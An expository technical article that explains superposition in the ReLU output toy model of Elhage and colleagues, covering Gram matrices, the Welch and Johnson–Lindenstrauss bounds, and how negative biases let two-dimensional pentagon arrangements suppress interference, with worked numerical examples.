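# Superposition in ReLU networks: how a layer stores more features than it has neurons

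## Features, neurons and the model Anthropic trained

Superposition means that a neural network layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French" or "this patch of the image contains a curve", together with a number that is zero when the property is absent. A layer with m dimensions can have at most m directions at right angles to one another. If it stores more than m features, some of their directions must overlap, so reading one feature also picks up traces of others. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can still store and recover more than m features, provided each feature is rarely present. Most of the authors worked at Anthropic, an AI company, and much of the later theory starts from the model they trained.

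### Activations, neurons and features

A neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer outputs a list of numbers called its activations. A list of m numbers is also a vector in m-dimensional space, so if a layer of three units outputs (0.7, 0, 1.4) for a photograph, (0.7, 0, 1.4) is the layer's activation vector for that photograph.

A neuron produces one number in the list. It multiplies each incoming number by a learned weight, adds up the products and a learned constant called the bias, and passes the total through an activation function. Here that function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. For example, a neuron with weights (1, −2) and bias 0.5 gets a total of 0.7 from the input (1, 0.4), which the ReLU keeps, and a total of −1.5 from the input (0, 1), which the ReLU replaces with 0.

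Where in the activation vector does a feature sit? Elhage and colleagues call a representation linear if every feature i has a fixed direction W_i in the activation space and the activation vector is the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its feature:

h = x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + … + xₙWₙ

The features may be complicated functions of the pixels or words. Only the last step, from feature values to activations, has to be linear. The best-known example comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in a language model. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen", as though the space had one direction for gender and another for royalty. A feature with its own neuron is a special case in which the direction runs along one axis of the space. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in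 *Zoom In*, described such neurons in InceptionV1, an image classifier, including families of neurons that respond to curves, with each neuron responding to a different orientation.

Features are hard to define. Elhage and colleagues consider three definitions. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it would include a blend of cat and car as well as cat and car themselves. The second, a property humans understand, excludes properties that a network has learned but people don't understand. They loosely adopt the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, and concede that it is slightly circular. Their experiments avoid the problem because the experimenter chooses the features.

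Sparsity, written S, is the probability that a feature is zero on a given input, and p = 1 − S is the probability that it is active. A feature that is active on one input in a hundred has S = 0.99. Many natural features are sparse. For example, most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to Martin Luther King.

Interpretability researchers would like to explain a network by describing each neuron and then the connections between them. This is difficult because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, and Olah and colleagues found no subtle property that the three share. If a neuron with five meanings feeds into another with five, the single weight between them represents 25 connections that nobody can examine separately.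 The problem seems worse in language models. The post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites an attempt to use GPT-4 to write short explanations of the roughly 307,000 neurons in GPT-2, an early language model. The explanations captured more than half of a neuron's variance in only 5,203 cases, under 2 per cent.

If a layer stores five thousand features in a thousand neurons, describing each neuron, however well, cannot list the features separately. Researchers therefore use sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite another network's activations as sums of a few learned directions. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained them with up to 34 million directions on a single layer of Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. However, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*,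 report that the neurons in language models are as sparse a basis as the directions from sparse autoencoders, and they trace circuits through the neurons directly. This result is compatible with superposition, since a computation can use few neurons even if each of them takes part in many features, but it weakens the claim that neurons are useless as units of analysis.

### The ReLU output model

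Elhage and colleagues asked whether a network can compress n numbers into m, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. The n numbers stand for the activations of an imagined larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. Nobody knows the true features of photographs or text, so the researchers had to use synthetic data. They built in the assumptions that natural features are sparse, outnumber neurons, and vary in importance.

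Each input x is a list of n feature values. Every x_i is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a value drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each feature can have its own sparsity, but the main experiments use one S for all. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that the uniform distribution is an arbitrary choice; an exponential or a power law would have been just as natural. Feature values are never negative, however, which matters for the decoder. With 20 features and S = 0.9, an input has two active features on average, and about 12 per cent of inputs are zero throughout. At S = 0.99, about 82 per cent are.

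The encoder is a matrix W with m rows and n columns that maps the input x to the hidden vector h = Wx. Column i of W is the feature direction Wᵢ, so h is the sum of the feature directions, each scaled by its feature's value. If only feature 3 is active, with value 0.8, then h = 0.8 W₃.

**The decoder.** The model applies the transpose of the same matrix, adds a bias for each feature, and ends with a ReLU:

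x' = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Written out for a single feature i, this becomes

x'_i = ReLU( ‖W_i‖² x_i + Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j + b_i )

The first term carries the value the decoder should return. The second is interference, a positive or negative contribution from other active features whose directions overlap with W_i. The inner products W_i · W_j form the Gram matrix WᵀW, which together with the biases determines the model's output for any input. A positive bias can supply the average value of a feature that the model does not store at all; for these data, that average is p/2. For a stored feature, a negative bias lets the ReLU discard small amounts of interference.

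**The loss.** Training minimises squared error, weighted by an importance I_i for each feature:

L = Σ_x Σ_i I_i (x_i − x'_i)²

The first experiment uses n = 20 features, m = 5 dimensions and importances I_i = 0.7^i, so an error on the twentieth feature adds about a thousandth as much to the loss as the same error on the first. The model has 100 weights and 20 biases. A larger version has 80 features in 20 dimensions, and its importances fall off more slowly, as 0.9^i.

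Anthropic also trained a linear model for comparison, x' = WᵀWx + b, which differs only in lacking the final ReLU. Its behaviour was already well understood. At its best, it keeps the m most important features and drops the rest, much as principal component analysis keeps the leading components of a data set. Any features beyond these m that the ReLU output model stores are therefore due to the ReLU.

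The decoder has no weights of its own and uses Wᵀ, the transpose of W. Elhage and colleagues give three reasons for this. First, with separate matrices a feature would have one direction for writing and another for reading, and it would be unclear which was "the" direction of the feature. Second, the transpose is a sensible guess at an inverse. If W is square and its columns are at right angles and of unit length, Wᵀ undoes it exactly, and they expected a good W to come close to having that property even with more columns than rows. Third, it worked. Tying the two matrices restricts the model, however. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) calculates the effect for a purely linear readout. Given n unit-length directions spread evenly over m dimensions, and uncorrelated features of equal variance, the tied readout has n/m times the squared error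 of the best linear readout.

Readers who know the ReLU from ordinary networks tend to put it in the wrong place here. In this model it acts on the n outputs. The m hidden units have no activation function, and h is a plain linear function of x. Elhage and colleagues justify the position of the ReLU by what happens downstream in a real network, where some activation function will follow once a later layer puts the features to use. (They also trained models with a ReLU on the hidden units, which behave differently.)

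The individual hidden units have no special status. Rotating every feature direction by the same rotation R leaves the Gram matrix unchanged, because (RW)ᵀ(RW) = WᵀRᵀRW = WᵀW. The outputs and the loss do not change either. Training therefore does not favor one rotation over another, and it makes little sense to ask what hidden unit 4 "means". Elhage and colleagues normally use the word "neuron" only for layers with a privileged basis, where something, usually an activation function, singles out the axes. By that usage their main model has hidden dimensions but no hidden neurons, even though they built it to help explain puzzling neurons.

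### Mixed neurons without overlap

The same rotation shows why a polysemantic neuron is not yet evidence of superposition. Shi and colleagues use the smallest possible case. Put two features in two dimensions, each on its own axis, so that W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1). Now turn both directions by 45 degrees. They become W₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and W₂ = (−0.71, 0.71), and the two hidden units hold

h₁ = 0.71 (x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = 0.71 (x₁ + x₂)

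Each unit now responds to both features, so both units are polysemantic. But W₁ and W₂ are still orthogonal, so projecting h onto W₁ gives x₁, whatever the value of x₂. The layer stores two features in two dimensions without interference, and rotating back by 45 degrees gives each feature its own unit again.

Superposition therefore has to be defined by the feature directions. Elhage and colleagues offer a formal test, that WᵀW is not invertible, but taken literally it is too weak. When n exceeds m, the matrix is never invertible, even for a model that stores five features at right angles and ignores the other fifteen. Shi and colleagues use a stricter definition, which requires every feature in the set to overlap with at least one other and a single decoder to recover all of them to within a stated error. A set of m or fewer features can still meet both conditions, so to show that a layer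 holds more features than it has dimensions, one must also count the features the decoder recovers.

The difference matters to anyone trying to undo the mixing. Some orthogonal transformation of the activations gives every feature its own axis in the rotated case, but none can when there are more features than dimensions. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways neurons could become mixed, including features stored in a non-linear form and memorisation schemes with no meaningful features. Its author had no concrete demonstration of any of these in a real model, and thought superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of observed polysemantic neurons.

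### Where the idea came from

The earliest reference to superposition in artificial networks that Elhage and colleagues know of is work by Sanjeev Arora and others on word embeddings. A word like "bank" has several senses but only one vector, and Arora's group suggested that this vector is a sum of the vectors for the separate senses. They also proposed a set of "atoms of discourse", a few of which combine to form each word's vector. Gabriel Goh applied the idea to deeper networks in the blog post *Decoding The Thought Vector*. He broke down the compressed vectors inside a face generator and an image captioner into sums of a few atoms, many of which had a recognisable meaning, such as a type of lighting or a person holding an umbrella. Goh also pointed out that a vector can hold far more atoms than it has entries, as long as few are present at once.

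The Circuits project, a series of studies of InceptionV1 led from OpenAI, applied the term to individual neurons. In one layer, Olah and colleagues found a neuron that detected cars by responding to car windows at the top of its receptive field and wheels at the bottom. They found no such neuron in the next layer, where the network had spread the car feature over several neurons that mostly detected dogs. They called this superposition, and proposed that it saves neurons and does little harm so long as cars and dogs seldom appear together. This was an interpretation of one circuit in one network, and nobody could check it against the network's true features. In the toy model of 2022, the features were known in advance.

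The 2022 paper was published with comments from outside researchers, several of whom had repeated its experiments. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research reproduced all the plots in two sections and one from a third, and found that the results depended a good deal on the choice of activation function. Tom McGrath of DeepMind reproduced the same two sections. He also solved the case of two features in one dimension exactly, without the bias, and found a solution that the original authors had missed. Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing of OpenAI got similar plots "with very little fuss". Spencer Becker-Kahn and Marius Hobbhahn also replicated parts of the paper, and Hobbhahn included the experiments with a ReLU on the hidden units. According to Elhage and colleagues, the replicators wrote their own code from the description in an early draft, which makes a programming error an unlikely explanation for the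 findings. However, the commenters had already discussed preliminary results with the authors, so they were not a random sample of sceptics. They also all trained much the same toy model on the same kind of synthetic data, so their agreement does not show whether larger networks behave the same way.

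## Why more vectors than dimensions cannot all be orthogonal

Before the bias and ReLU are applied, Anthropic's model returns every feature at full strength and without interference only if its Gram matrix WᵀW is the n × n identity, with ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else. No choice of W produces this matrix when the number of features, n, exceeds the number of hidden dimensions, m. For unit-length feature directions, the total overlap then has a minimum that depends only on n and m.

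### The rank argument

The rank of a matrix is the number of linearly independent columns it has. Every column of WᵀW is a weighted sum of the m columns of Wᵀ, so WᵀW has rank at most m. The n × n identity has rank n. If n is larger than m, the two matrices must differ, whatever weights training produces. If all the feature directions have length 1, the diagonal is already correct, so the difference must be in the off-diagonal entries, which are the overlaps between features.

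The same shortage of rank affects the inputs. A matrix with more columns than rows sends some nonzero vector v to zero, so x and x + v have the same hidden vector and no decoder of any kind can tell them apart. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Their three features are the amounts of red, green and blue, stored in a plane along directions 120 degrees apart:

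W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−1/2, √3/2), W₃ = (−1/2, −√3/2)

The three directions add up to zero, so here v = (1, 1, 1). A dark red with values (1/3, 0, 0) and a salmon with values (1, 2/3, 2/3) differ by 2/3 in every value, so both have the same hidden vector, (1/3, 0). If a colour may contain at most two of the three features, salmon is no longer permitted, and every remaining colour has its own hidden vector even though the directions overlap as much as before.

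When n unit vectors outnumber the dimensions of their space, their largest overlap cannot be made arbitrarily small. Fickus and Watson (2015) give a short argument for this in *Detailing the equivalence between real equiangular tight frames*. The largest overlap varies continuously with the vectors, and the possible sets of n unit vectors form a closed and bounded space, so some arrangement attains the smallest value. That value cannot be zero, because n unit vectors cannot all be orthogonal in fewer than n dimensions.

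### The least possible overlap

Assume from here on that every W_i has length 1. The Gram matrix then has trace n, the trace being the sum of its diagonal entries. The trace also equals the sum of the eigenvalues, of which at most m are nonzero because the rank is at most m. Call them λ₁, …, λₘ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

n² = (λ₁ + … + λₘ)² ≤ m (λ₁² + … + λₘ²)

so the squared eigenvalues add up to at least n²/m. For a symmetric matrix this sum equals the sum of all squared entries. The n diagonal entries contribute 1 each, and subtracting them leaves the overlaps:

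Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)² ≥ n²/m − n = n(n − m)/m

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Equality requires all m eigenvalues to be n/m, or equivalently WWᵀ = (n/m) I. Vectors with this property form a tight frame. For any vector h, the squares of the n inner products W_i · h add up to n/m times the squared length of h, so the vectors cover every direction equally. Fickus and Watson derive the bound in a different way. Their derivation also shows that the total overlap exceeds its minimum by the sum of the squared entries of WWᵀ − (n/m) I, which measures how far the vectors are from being a tight frame.

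In a tight frame of unit vectors, setting h = W_i shows that the squared overlaps of feature i with all the others add up to n/m − 1, which is 1 when there are twice as many features as dimensions. Elhage and colleagues plot this sum for each feature in their trained models. They point out that when it is 1 or more, some combination of other features can activate the direction W_i as strongly as feature i does.

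A bound on the worst pair follows by averaging. There are n(n − 1) ordered pairs, and the largest squared overlap is at least the mean, so the coherence μ, the largest absolute overlap between two different directions, satisfies

μ ≥ √( (n − m) / (m(n − 1)) )

This is the Welch bound, which is close to 1/√m when n is much larger than m. Vectors can meet it only if they form an equiangular tight frame, which is a tight frame whose overlaps all have the same absolute value. Fickus and Watson give an example with 16 vectors in six dimensions, where every overlap is +1/3 or −1/3. Such frames are rare, and according to *Low-Coherence Frames from Group Fourier Matrices* (2015), the Welch bound is often difficult to meet and is impossible to meet for some values of n and m. In the plane, for instance, at most three lines can all make the same angle with one another.

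The total squared overlap and the maximum overlap, or coherence, can rank arrangements differently. Four vectors in a plane, arranged as two antipodal pairs with one pair along each axis, have a total squared overlap of 4, the least possible, but a coherence of 1, the worst possible. Rearranging the vectors along four lines spaced 45 degrees apart lowers the coherence to 0.71 and leaves the total at 4. Elhage and colleagues note that compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, traditionally uses the maximum, whereas the loss of a linear model depends on the sum of squares.

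### From the plane to a thousand dimensions

The bounds look very different in two dimensions and in a thousand.

| Arrangement | Least total overlap | Actual total | Welch bound | Largest overlap (absolute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 vectors in a plane, 120° apart | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 vectors in a plane, 72° apart | 7.5 | 7.5 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| 10,000 random vectors in 1,000 dimensions | 90,000 | about 100,000 | 0.03 | about 0.18 |

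Each pair of the three colour directions has an overlap of −1/2. The squared overlaps of the six ordered pairs are 1/4 each and sum to 1.5, and the Welch bound is √(1/4) = 1/2. The directions form an equiangular tight frame and meet both bounds exactly.

With five evenly spaced vectors, each one has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with overlap 0.309, and two at 144 degrees, with overlap −0.809. The squared overlaps add up to 1.5 for each vector and 7.5 for all five, so the pentagon is a tight frame. Its coherence of 0.809 is well above the Welch bound of 0.61, but no other arrangement of five vectors in the plane does better. Five lines through a point divide a half-turn into five angles, the smallest of which is at most 36 degrees, so at least one pair of vectors has an overlap of magnitude cos 36° = 0.809 or more.

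For 10,000 vectors in 1,000 dimensions the Welch bound is 0.030, and the typical overlap between randomly chosen directions is already close to it. Cai, Fan and Jiang (2013) show in *Distributions of Angles in Random Packing on Spheres* that, as the dimension grows, the overlap of a random pair approaches a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√m, here 0.032. But 10,000 vectors make some 50 million pairs, and a few of these overlap much more. Their formula for the extreme angles gives a median of about 0.18 for the largest overlap, which is six times the Welch bound and equivalent to an angle of roughly 80 degrees. The total squared overlap of random directions, however, is only about 11 per cent above the smallest possible value.

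For each of the 10,000 directions, the squared overlaps with all the others sum to about 10, even though hardly any single overlap exceeds 0.1 in size. If every feature were active at once with independent positive and negative values, the interference in a feature's readout would have about ten times the variance of the feature itself.

### How many nearly orthogonal directions fit

If one fixes a small overlap and asks how many directions stay within it, the answer grows exponentially with the dimension. The usual reference is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984. For any n points, in a space of any dimension, there is a map into a space of dimension of order ε⁻² log n that changes each squared distance by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Apply it to n perpendicular unit vectors together with the origin. Their squared lengths stay close to 1 and the squared distances between them close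 to 2, and since

a · b = (‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − ‖a − b‖²)/2

their inner products stay within 2ε of zero. Read backwards, m dimensions have room for a number of nearly orthogonal directions that is exponential in ε²m.

Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, use random signs to prove that about exp(mμ²/4) directions can fit in m dimensions with no two overlapping by more than μ. They set each entry of W to +1/√m or −1/√m by a coin toss, so every column has length 1. The overlap of two columns is then an average of m random signs. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far such averages stray from zero, bounds the probability of an overlap beyond μ by 2 exp(−mμ²/2). Adding this bound over all n(n − 1)/2 pairs of columns gives a total below n² exp(−mμ²/2). If n is less than exp(mμ²/4), the total is less than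 1, so at least one outcome of the coin tosses has no pair overlapping by more than μ.

The exponent contains the square of μ, so the guarantee is weak at moderate widths. The widths below are those of the smallest GPT-2, the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, and GPT-3.

| Dimensions m | Guaranteed directions, μ = 0.1 | Guaranteed directions, μ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 768 | 6 | about 2,200 |
| 4,096 | about 28,000 | about 6 × 10¹⁷ |
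| 12,288 | about 2 × 10¹³ | about 2 × 10⁵³ |

Six directions in 768 dimensions is far too low, since the axes alone supply 768 with no overlap. Luisto (2025), in *A short survey on almost orthogonal vectors*, warns that results of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss type tend to give poor estimates below several thousand dimensions. These estimates are lower limits, and explicit constructions can do far better. In 1,024 dimensions, for example, adding 1,024 mutually orthogonal vectors whose entries are all ±1/32 to the 1,024 axes gives 2,048 directions with no overlap above 1/32, or about 0.031. The random argument guarantees only 12 directions there, even when overlaps up to 0.1 are allowed.

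A sharper version of the rank argument also gives an upper limit on the number of vectors, n. Garg and colleagues use a theorem by Noga Alon: an n × n matrix with ones on its diagonal and all other entries smaller than μ in absolute value has rank at least of order log n / (μ² log(1/μ)), provided μ lies between 1/√n and 1/2. The Gram matrix has rank at most m, so n can be at most exponential in mμ² log(1/μ). The random construction achieves this growth rate except for the factor log(1/μ). For the original lemma, about distances in arbitrary sets of points, Larsen and Nelson proved in *Optimality of the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma* (2016) that a dimension of order ε⁻² log n is necessary as well as sufficient over nearly the whole range of ε.

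The lemma limits the overlap between each pair of directions, but an activation vector is a sum of several directions, and their overlaps can add up. The lemma therefore does not guarantee that a layer with 12,288 dimensions can store trillions of features and read them back in any combination. The colour example extends to any dimension. For instance, 1,001 unit vectors fit into 1,000 dimensions with an overlap of exactly −0.001 between every pair, the smallest size the Welch bound allows. But these vectors add up to zero. If all the features are active with value 1, each readout gets 1 from its own feature and −0.001 from each of the 1,000 others, for a total of 0, and the hidden vector is the same as for an empty input. In general, k other active features with values up to 1 can shift a readout by as much as kμ, so a usable count of features needs a limit on k as well as on μ.

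### What overlap costs a linear decoder

Shi and colleagues turn these geometric bounds into reconstruction errors. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated, with mean zero and variance 1, and that a linear decoder reads feature i along a direction V_i. The decoder returns VᵀWx, and its expected squared error, summed over all features, is the sum of the squared entries of VᵀW − I. Like the Gram matrix, VᵀW has rank at most m. Any n × n matrix of rank at most m differs from the identity by at least n − m in this measure, so every linear decoder has at least that much error.

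A layer that stores m features at right angles and drops the others has the same error, since each dropped feature adds its variance of 1 to the error. So when all features matter equally, sharing dimensions doesn't reduce a linear decoder's error. When they differ in importance, dropping the least important ones is better, which is why Anthropic's linear comparison model kept only the top m.

For a tied decoder (V = W) with feature directions of length 1, the error is the total squared overlap, so it is at least n(n − m)/m. (Shi and colleagues omit the factor n in one place, but their main formula includes it.) For the arrangements in the table, the minimum errors of untied and tied decoders are 1 and 1.5 for the triangle, 3 and 7.5 for the pentagon, and 9,000 and 90,000 for 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions. A decoder that always returned zero would have an error of n, which is 10,000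 in the last case. A tied linear decoder with unit-length directions therefore has a larger error than a decoder that always returns zero whenever n exceeds 2m.

Scaling down the readout reduces the error. For a tight frame, multiplying the tied readout by m/n gives the best linear decoder, with an error of n − m. A tied model can achieve the same error by shortening its feature directions to a squared length of m/n. It then returns each feature at m/n of its true value, plus reduced interference. Sparser features do not help a linear decoder, because their variance and the error shrink in the same proportion. On average, a fraction (n − m)/n of the variance remains unexplained however sparse the features are.

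Overlap between feature directions does not necessarily harm readout if the reading directions can differ from them. For example, W₁ = (1, 0) and W₂ = (0.8, 0.6) overlap by 0.8, but reading along V₁ = (1, −4/3) and V₂ = (0, 5/3) recovers both features exactly, because V₁ is orthogonal to W₂ and V₂ to W₁. Garg and colleagues prove that, even with many more features than dimensions, the feature directions can be almost parallel to one another while a linear decoder still reads any few active features accurately. Their construction adds one long vector to every feature direction and a different, nearly orthogonal long vector to every reading direction. If feature and reading directions must instead have lengths close to 1, accurate readout requires each reading direction to align with its feature direction and different feature directions to be nearly orthogonal.

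This makes overlaps in real networks harder to interpret. Luisto measured the cosine similarity, the overlap after rescaling to unit length, between the vectors that several language models assign to individual tokens (words or pieces of words). The average was 0.27 in the smallest GPT-2, while random directions in 768 dimensions would average zero with a standard deviation of 0.036. Luisto points out that token vectors are probably combinations of many features, so these numbers do not measure the overlaps between features. A component common to all the vectors would also raise every cosine similarity, but Garg and colleagues' argument implies that it need not make the features harder to read.

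Elhage and colleagues introduce superposition as storage along "almost-orthogonal directions". The phrase suits a layer with a thousand dimensions, but not the tiny models in which they first demonstrated the effect, where an antipodal pair has an overlap of −1 and a pentagon has overlaps of −0.81. At this size the sign of an overlap matters as much as its magnitude, but the bounds above square every overlap, which removes the sign. Reversing the third colour direction, for example, changes W₃ to (1/2, √3/2). The total is still 1.5, the coherence is still 1/2, and the best linear decoder has the same error. But if only red is active, with value 1, the tied readouts change from (1, −0.5, −0.5) to (1, −0.5, 0.5). A ReLU without a bias turns the original readouts into (1, 0, 0), which is correct, but it turns the new ones into (1, 0, 0.5), which gives blue a value of 0.5 when it should be 0.

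## How the ReLU and the bias keep only the intended feature

When overlap with other features makes an absent feature's readout negative, the ReLU sets it to zero. Overlap therefore produces a false reading only when it pushes the readout up and the bias doesn't cancel the increase.

### Signal, interference and bias

The input to the ReLU for feature i, called the pre-activation, is the sum of the signal ‖W_i‖² x_i, the interference Σ_{j≠i} (W_i · W_j) x_j, and the bias b_i.

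Suppose only feature j is active, with value v. Every other output i should then be zero, and its pre-activation is (W_i · W_j)v + b_i. If the overlap W_i · W_j is negative, the ReLU returns exactly zero even with zero bias, however large v is. A linear decoder would return the negative number, which would add to the squared error. If the overlap is positive, say 0.2, and the bias is zero, output i is 0.2v instead of zero. A bias of −0.2 makes the pre-activation 0.2v − 0.2, which is never above zero for v up to 1. Elhage and colleagues describe this as turning small positive interference into negative interference. They also say their trained models tend to have negative overlaps because negative interference adds no error when only one feature is active.

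Negative interference does cause an error when feature i is active too. If two features of unit length overlap by −0.5 and both have the value 1, each pre-activation is 1 − 0.5, and the model returns 0.5 for both instead of 1. The ReLU can't correct this because it only changes negative pre-activations.

The bias also supplies the mean value, p/2, of a feature that the model does not store, but this reduces the error only slightly when features are rare. Always returning zero gives an expected squared error of p/3. Returning the mean lowers that error by p²/4, a reduction of 7.5 per cent at p = 0.1 and less than 1 per cent at p = 0.01.

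Training can miss even this small gain. *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2023) analyses Anthropic's model in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input has exactly one active feature. With six features, the mean of each is 1/12. For a model that stores five of the six in a plane, the paper finds that the gradient is zero when the sixth bias is 1/12 and also when it is any negative number. A negative bias keeps the sixth output at zero, so a small change in the bias does not affect the loss, and gradient descent leaves the bias where it is. The loss is 0.0687 with a negative bias and 0.0618 with a bias of 1/12.

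For a stored feature, a positive bias produces a false reading on every empty input, and at high sparsity most inputs may be empty.

### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case of superposition has two features and one hidden dimension, with W = [1, −1]. The hidden value is h = x₁ − x₂, and the two readouts are h and −h. With zero biases, the model returns ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). If only feature 1 is active, h is positive and the model returns x₁ and 0. If only feature 2 is active, h is negative and the model returns 0 and x₂. The hidden value can carry both features because its sign indicates which one is active.

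The scheme breaks down when both are active. Shi and colleagues work out the consequences for on/off features, which have the value 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. When both are on, h is zero and the model reports both as absent. This happens with probability p² and gives a squared error of 1 on each feature. Dividing by the variance of a feature, p(1 − p), gives the share of variance that the decoder fails to reproduce, and subtracting that share from 1 gives

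R² = 1 − p²/(p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

An R² of 1 means perfect recovery, and 0 means recovery no better than always returning the mean. The formula gives an R² of 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01.

A linear decoder can explain at most half of the variance here, however rare the features are, because it leaves at least (n − m)/n unexplained. The two features share this loss equally. At p = 0.01, the best linear estimate of x₁ is 0.01 + h/2, which is 0.51 when only feature 1 is on and −0.49 when only feature 2 is on. The ReLU decoder explains more variance than the best linear decoder only when the features are sparse enough that p is below 1/3, and it explains none at p = 1/2.

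Features with graded values lose less when they coincide. If x₁ = 0.8 and x₂ = 0.3, the model returns 0.5 and 0, so the error on each feature is 0.3, the smaller of the two values. For values drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the mean square of the smaller value is 1/6, which gives

R² = 1 − 2p/(4 − 3p)

or about 0.95 at p = 0.1. The linear limit is still 1/2.

Interpretability researchers often test whether a layer represents a feature by fitting a linear probe, a linear readout trained on labelled examples. Shi and colleagues point out that a layer may represent a feature even if such a probe scores low. In the one-dimensional example, a linear probe would leave half the variance unexplained, even though a ReLU recovers both features almost perfectly when they are rare.

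### How far negative overlaps can go

The three colour directions, 120 degrees apart in a plane, work the same way as the antipodal pair. Without a bias, the ReLU recovers any single active feature exactly, whatever its value.

When two features are active, the model reconstructs their values incorrectly. It returns 0.5 and 0.5 for values of 1 and 1, and 0.8 and 0 for values of 1 and 0.4. The hidden vector still contains enough information to correct these errors, as long as no more than two features are active. Subtracting the smallest of the three readouts from each of them and multiplying by 2/3 recovers all three values exactly. The ReLU cannot do this because it acts on each output separately. If all three features can be active, no decoder can distinguish (1, 1, 1) from an empty input, because the three directions add up to zero.

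In a plane, a model can store at most four features with no positive overlaps, arranged as two antipodal pairs. With five directions, the five gaps between neighboring directions add up to 360 degrees, so at least one gap is 72 degrees or less, and the two directions on either side of it have a positive overlap.

In m dimensions, at most 2m directions can have no positive overlaps with one another. If we pick one direction, u, from such a set and remove from each of the others its component along u, no overlap increases, because the removal subtracts a product of two numbers that are both negative or zero. Only a direction exactly opposite u can disappear, and the set can contain only one of those, since two would overlap positively. The remaining directions lie in a space with one fewer dimension, where the same step applies. Each step therefore removes one dimension and at most two directions,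 u and its opposite.

With more than 2m stored features, the decoder also cannot recover graded features exactly, even on inputs with a single active feature. At least two directions then overlap positively, so at least one of their outputs needs a negative bias to stay at zero when the other feature is active. With that bias, the output is also zero for sufficiently small values of its own feature.

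### The pentagon

Five features in a plane are the simplest case in which the bias is necessary. Place five unit-length directions 72 degrees apart and activate feature 1 with value 1. The readouts, in order around the circle, are

1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809, 0.309

The ReLU removes the two negative numbers, but the two neighbours still read 0.309. A bias of −0.309 on every output reduces the neighbours to zero and feature 1 to 0.691. To bring feature 1 back to 1, multiply everything by 1/0.691 = 1.447. The scaling can take place before the ReLU, because multiplying its input by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. The Gram matrix WᵀW is then 1.447 times its original size, and the bias is −0.309 × 1.447 = −0.447. The pre-activations become

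1, 0, −1.618, −1.618, 0

and the model returns 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Since the Gram matrix contains products of two directions, each direction grows by the square root of 1.447, to a length of about 1.20.

The required length follows from a simple condition. If an isolated input of 1 is to return 1, then ‖W_i‖² + b_i = 1, so

‖W_i‖² = 1 − b_i

Here b_i is negative, so the direction is longer than 1. Elhage and colleagues give the same explanation for trained pentagons whose points lie outside the unit circle, but the formula they print is ‖W_i‖ = 1/(1 − b_i). With a negative bias, this formula would make the directions shorter. It gives the right number, 1.447, if b_i stands for the positive threshold of 0.309 before rescaling and the left side is the squared length. (Elsewhere in the same article the bias appears with a minus sign, as ReLU(WᵀWx − b).)

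The rescaled decoder is correct for an input of 1 and for an empty input, but it returns any single active value v between 0 and 1 as ReLU(1.447v − 0.447). An input of 0.5 returns 0.28, and inputs below 0.31 return 0. If values are uniformly distributed, almost a third of all activations are lost. Rescaling makes the readout steeper so that it is correct at 1, but values between 0 and 1 still read too low.

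Inputs with two active features cause larger errors. Features 1 and 3 are 144 degrees apart. If both have the value 1, each has a readout of 1 − 0.809 = 0.191 before rescaling, which is below the threshold, so both outputs are 0. Feature 2 lies between them and receives 0.309 from each, so after rescaling and the bias its output is 0.45 instead of 0. A better decoder could not fix this, because W₁ + W₃ = 0.618W₂, which makes the hidden vector the same as for feature 2 alone at 0.618. If the two active features are neighbours, their interference is positive and both outputs are 1.45 instead of 1.

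Inputs with more than one active feature are uncommon at the sparsity for which Elhage and colleagues report a regular pentagon. Each of the five features is active with probability 0.05, so about 77 per cent of inputs have no active features, 20 per cent have one, and only 2 per cent have more.

### Why training chooses a weaker bias

For graded features, leaving some interference is better than removing all of it. Chen and colleagues show that when every input has one active feature, a regular pentagon is stationary under training at a squared length of 1.370 and a bias of −0.282. This is a weaker threshold than the −0.447 needed to keep both neighbours at zero. The errors below are the squared errors for each setting, summed over all five outputs, when a single feature is active with a uniformly distributed value. A decoder that always returned zero would have an error of 0.333.

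| Pentagon with | Squared length | Bias | Input 1 reads | Input 0.5 reads | Each neighbour reads, at input 1 | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bias | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.31 | 0.064 |
| Bias without rescaling | 1 | −0.309 | 0.69 | 0.19 | 0 | 0.076 |
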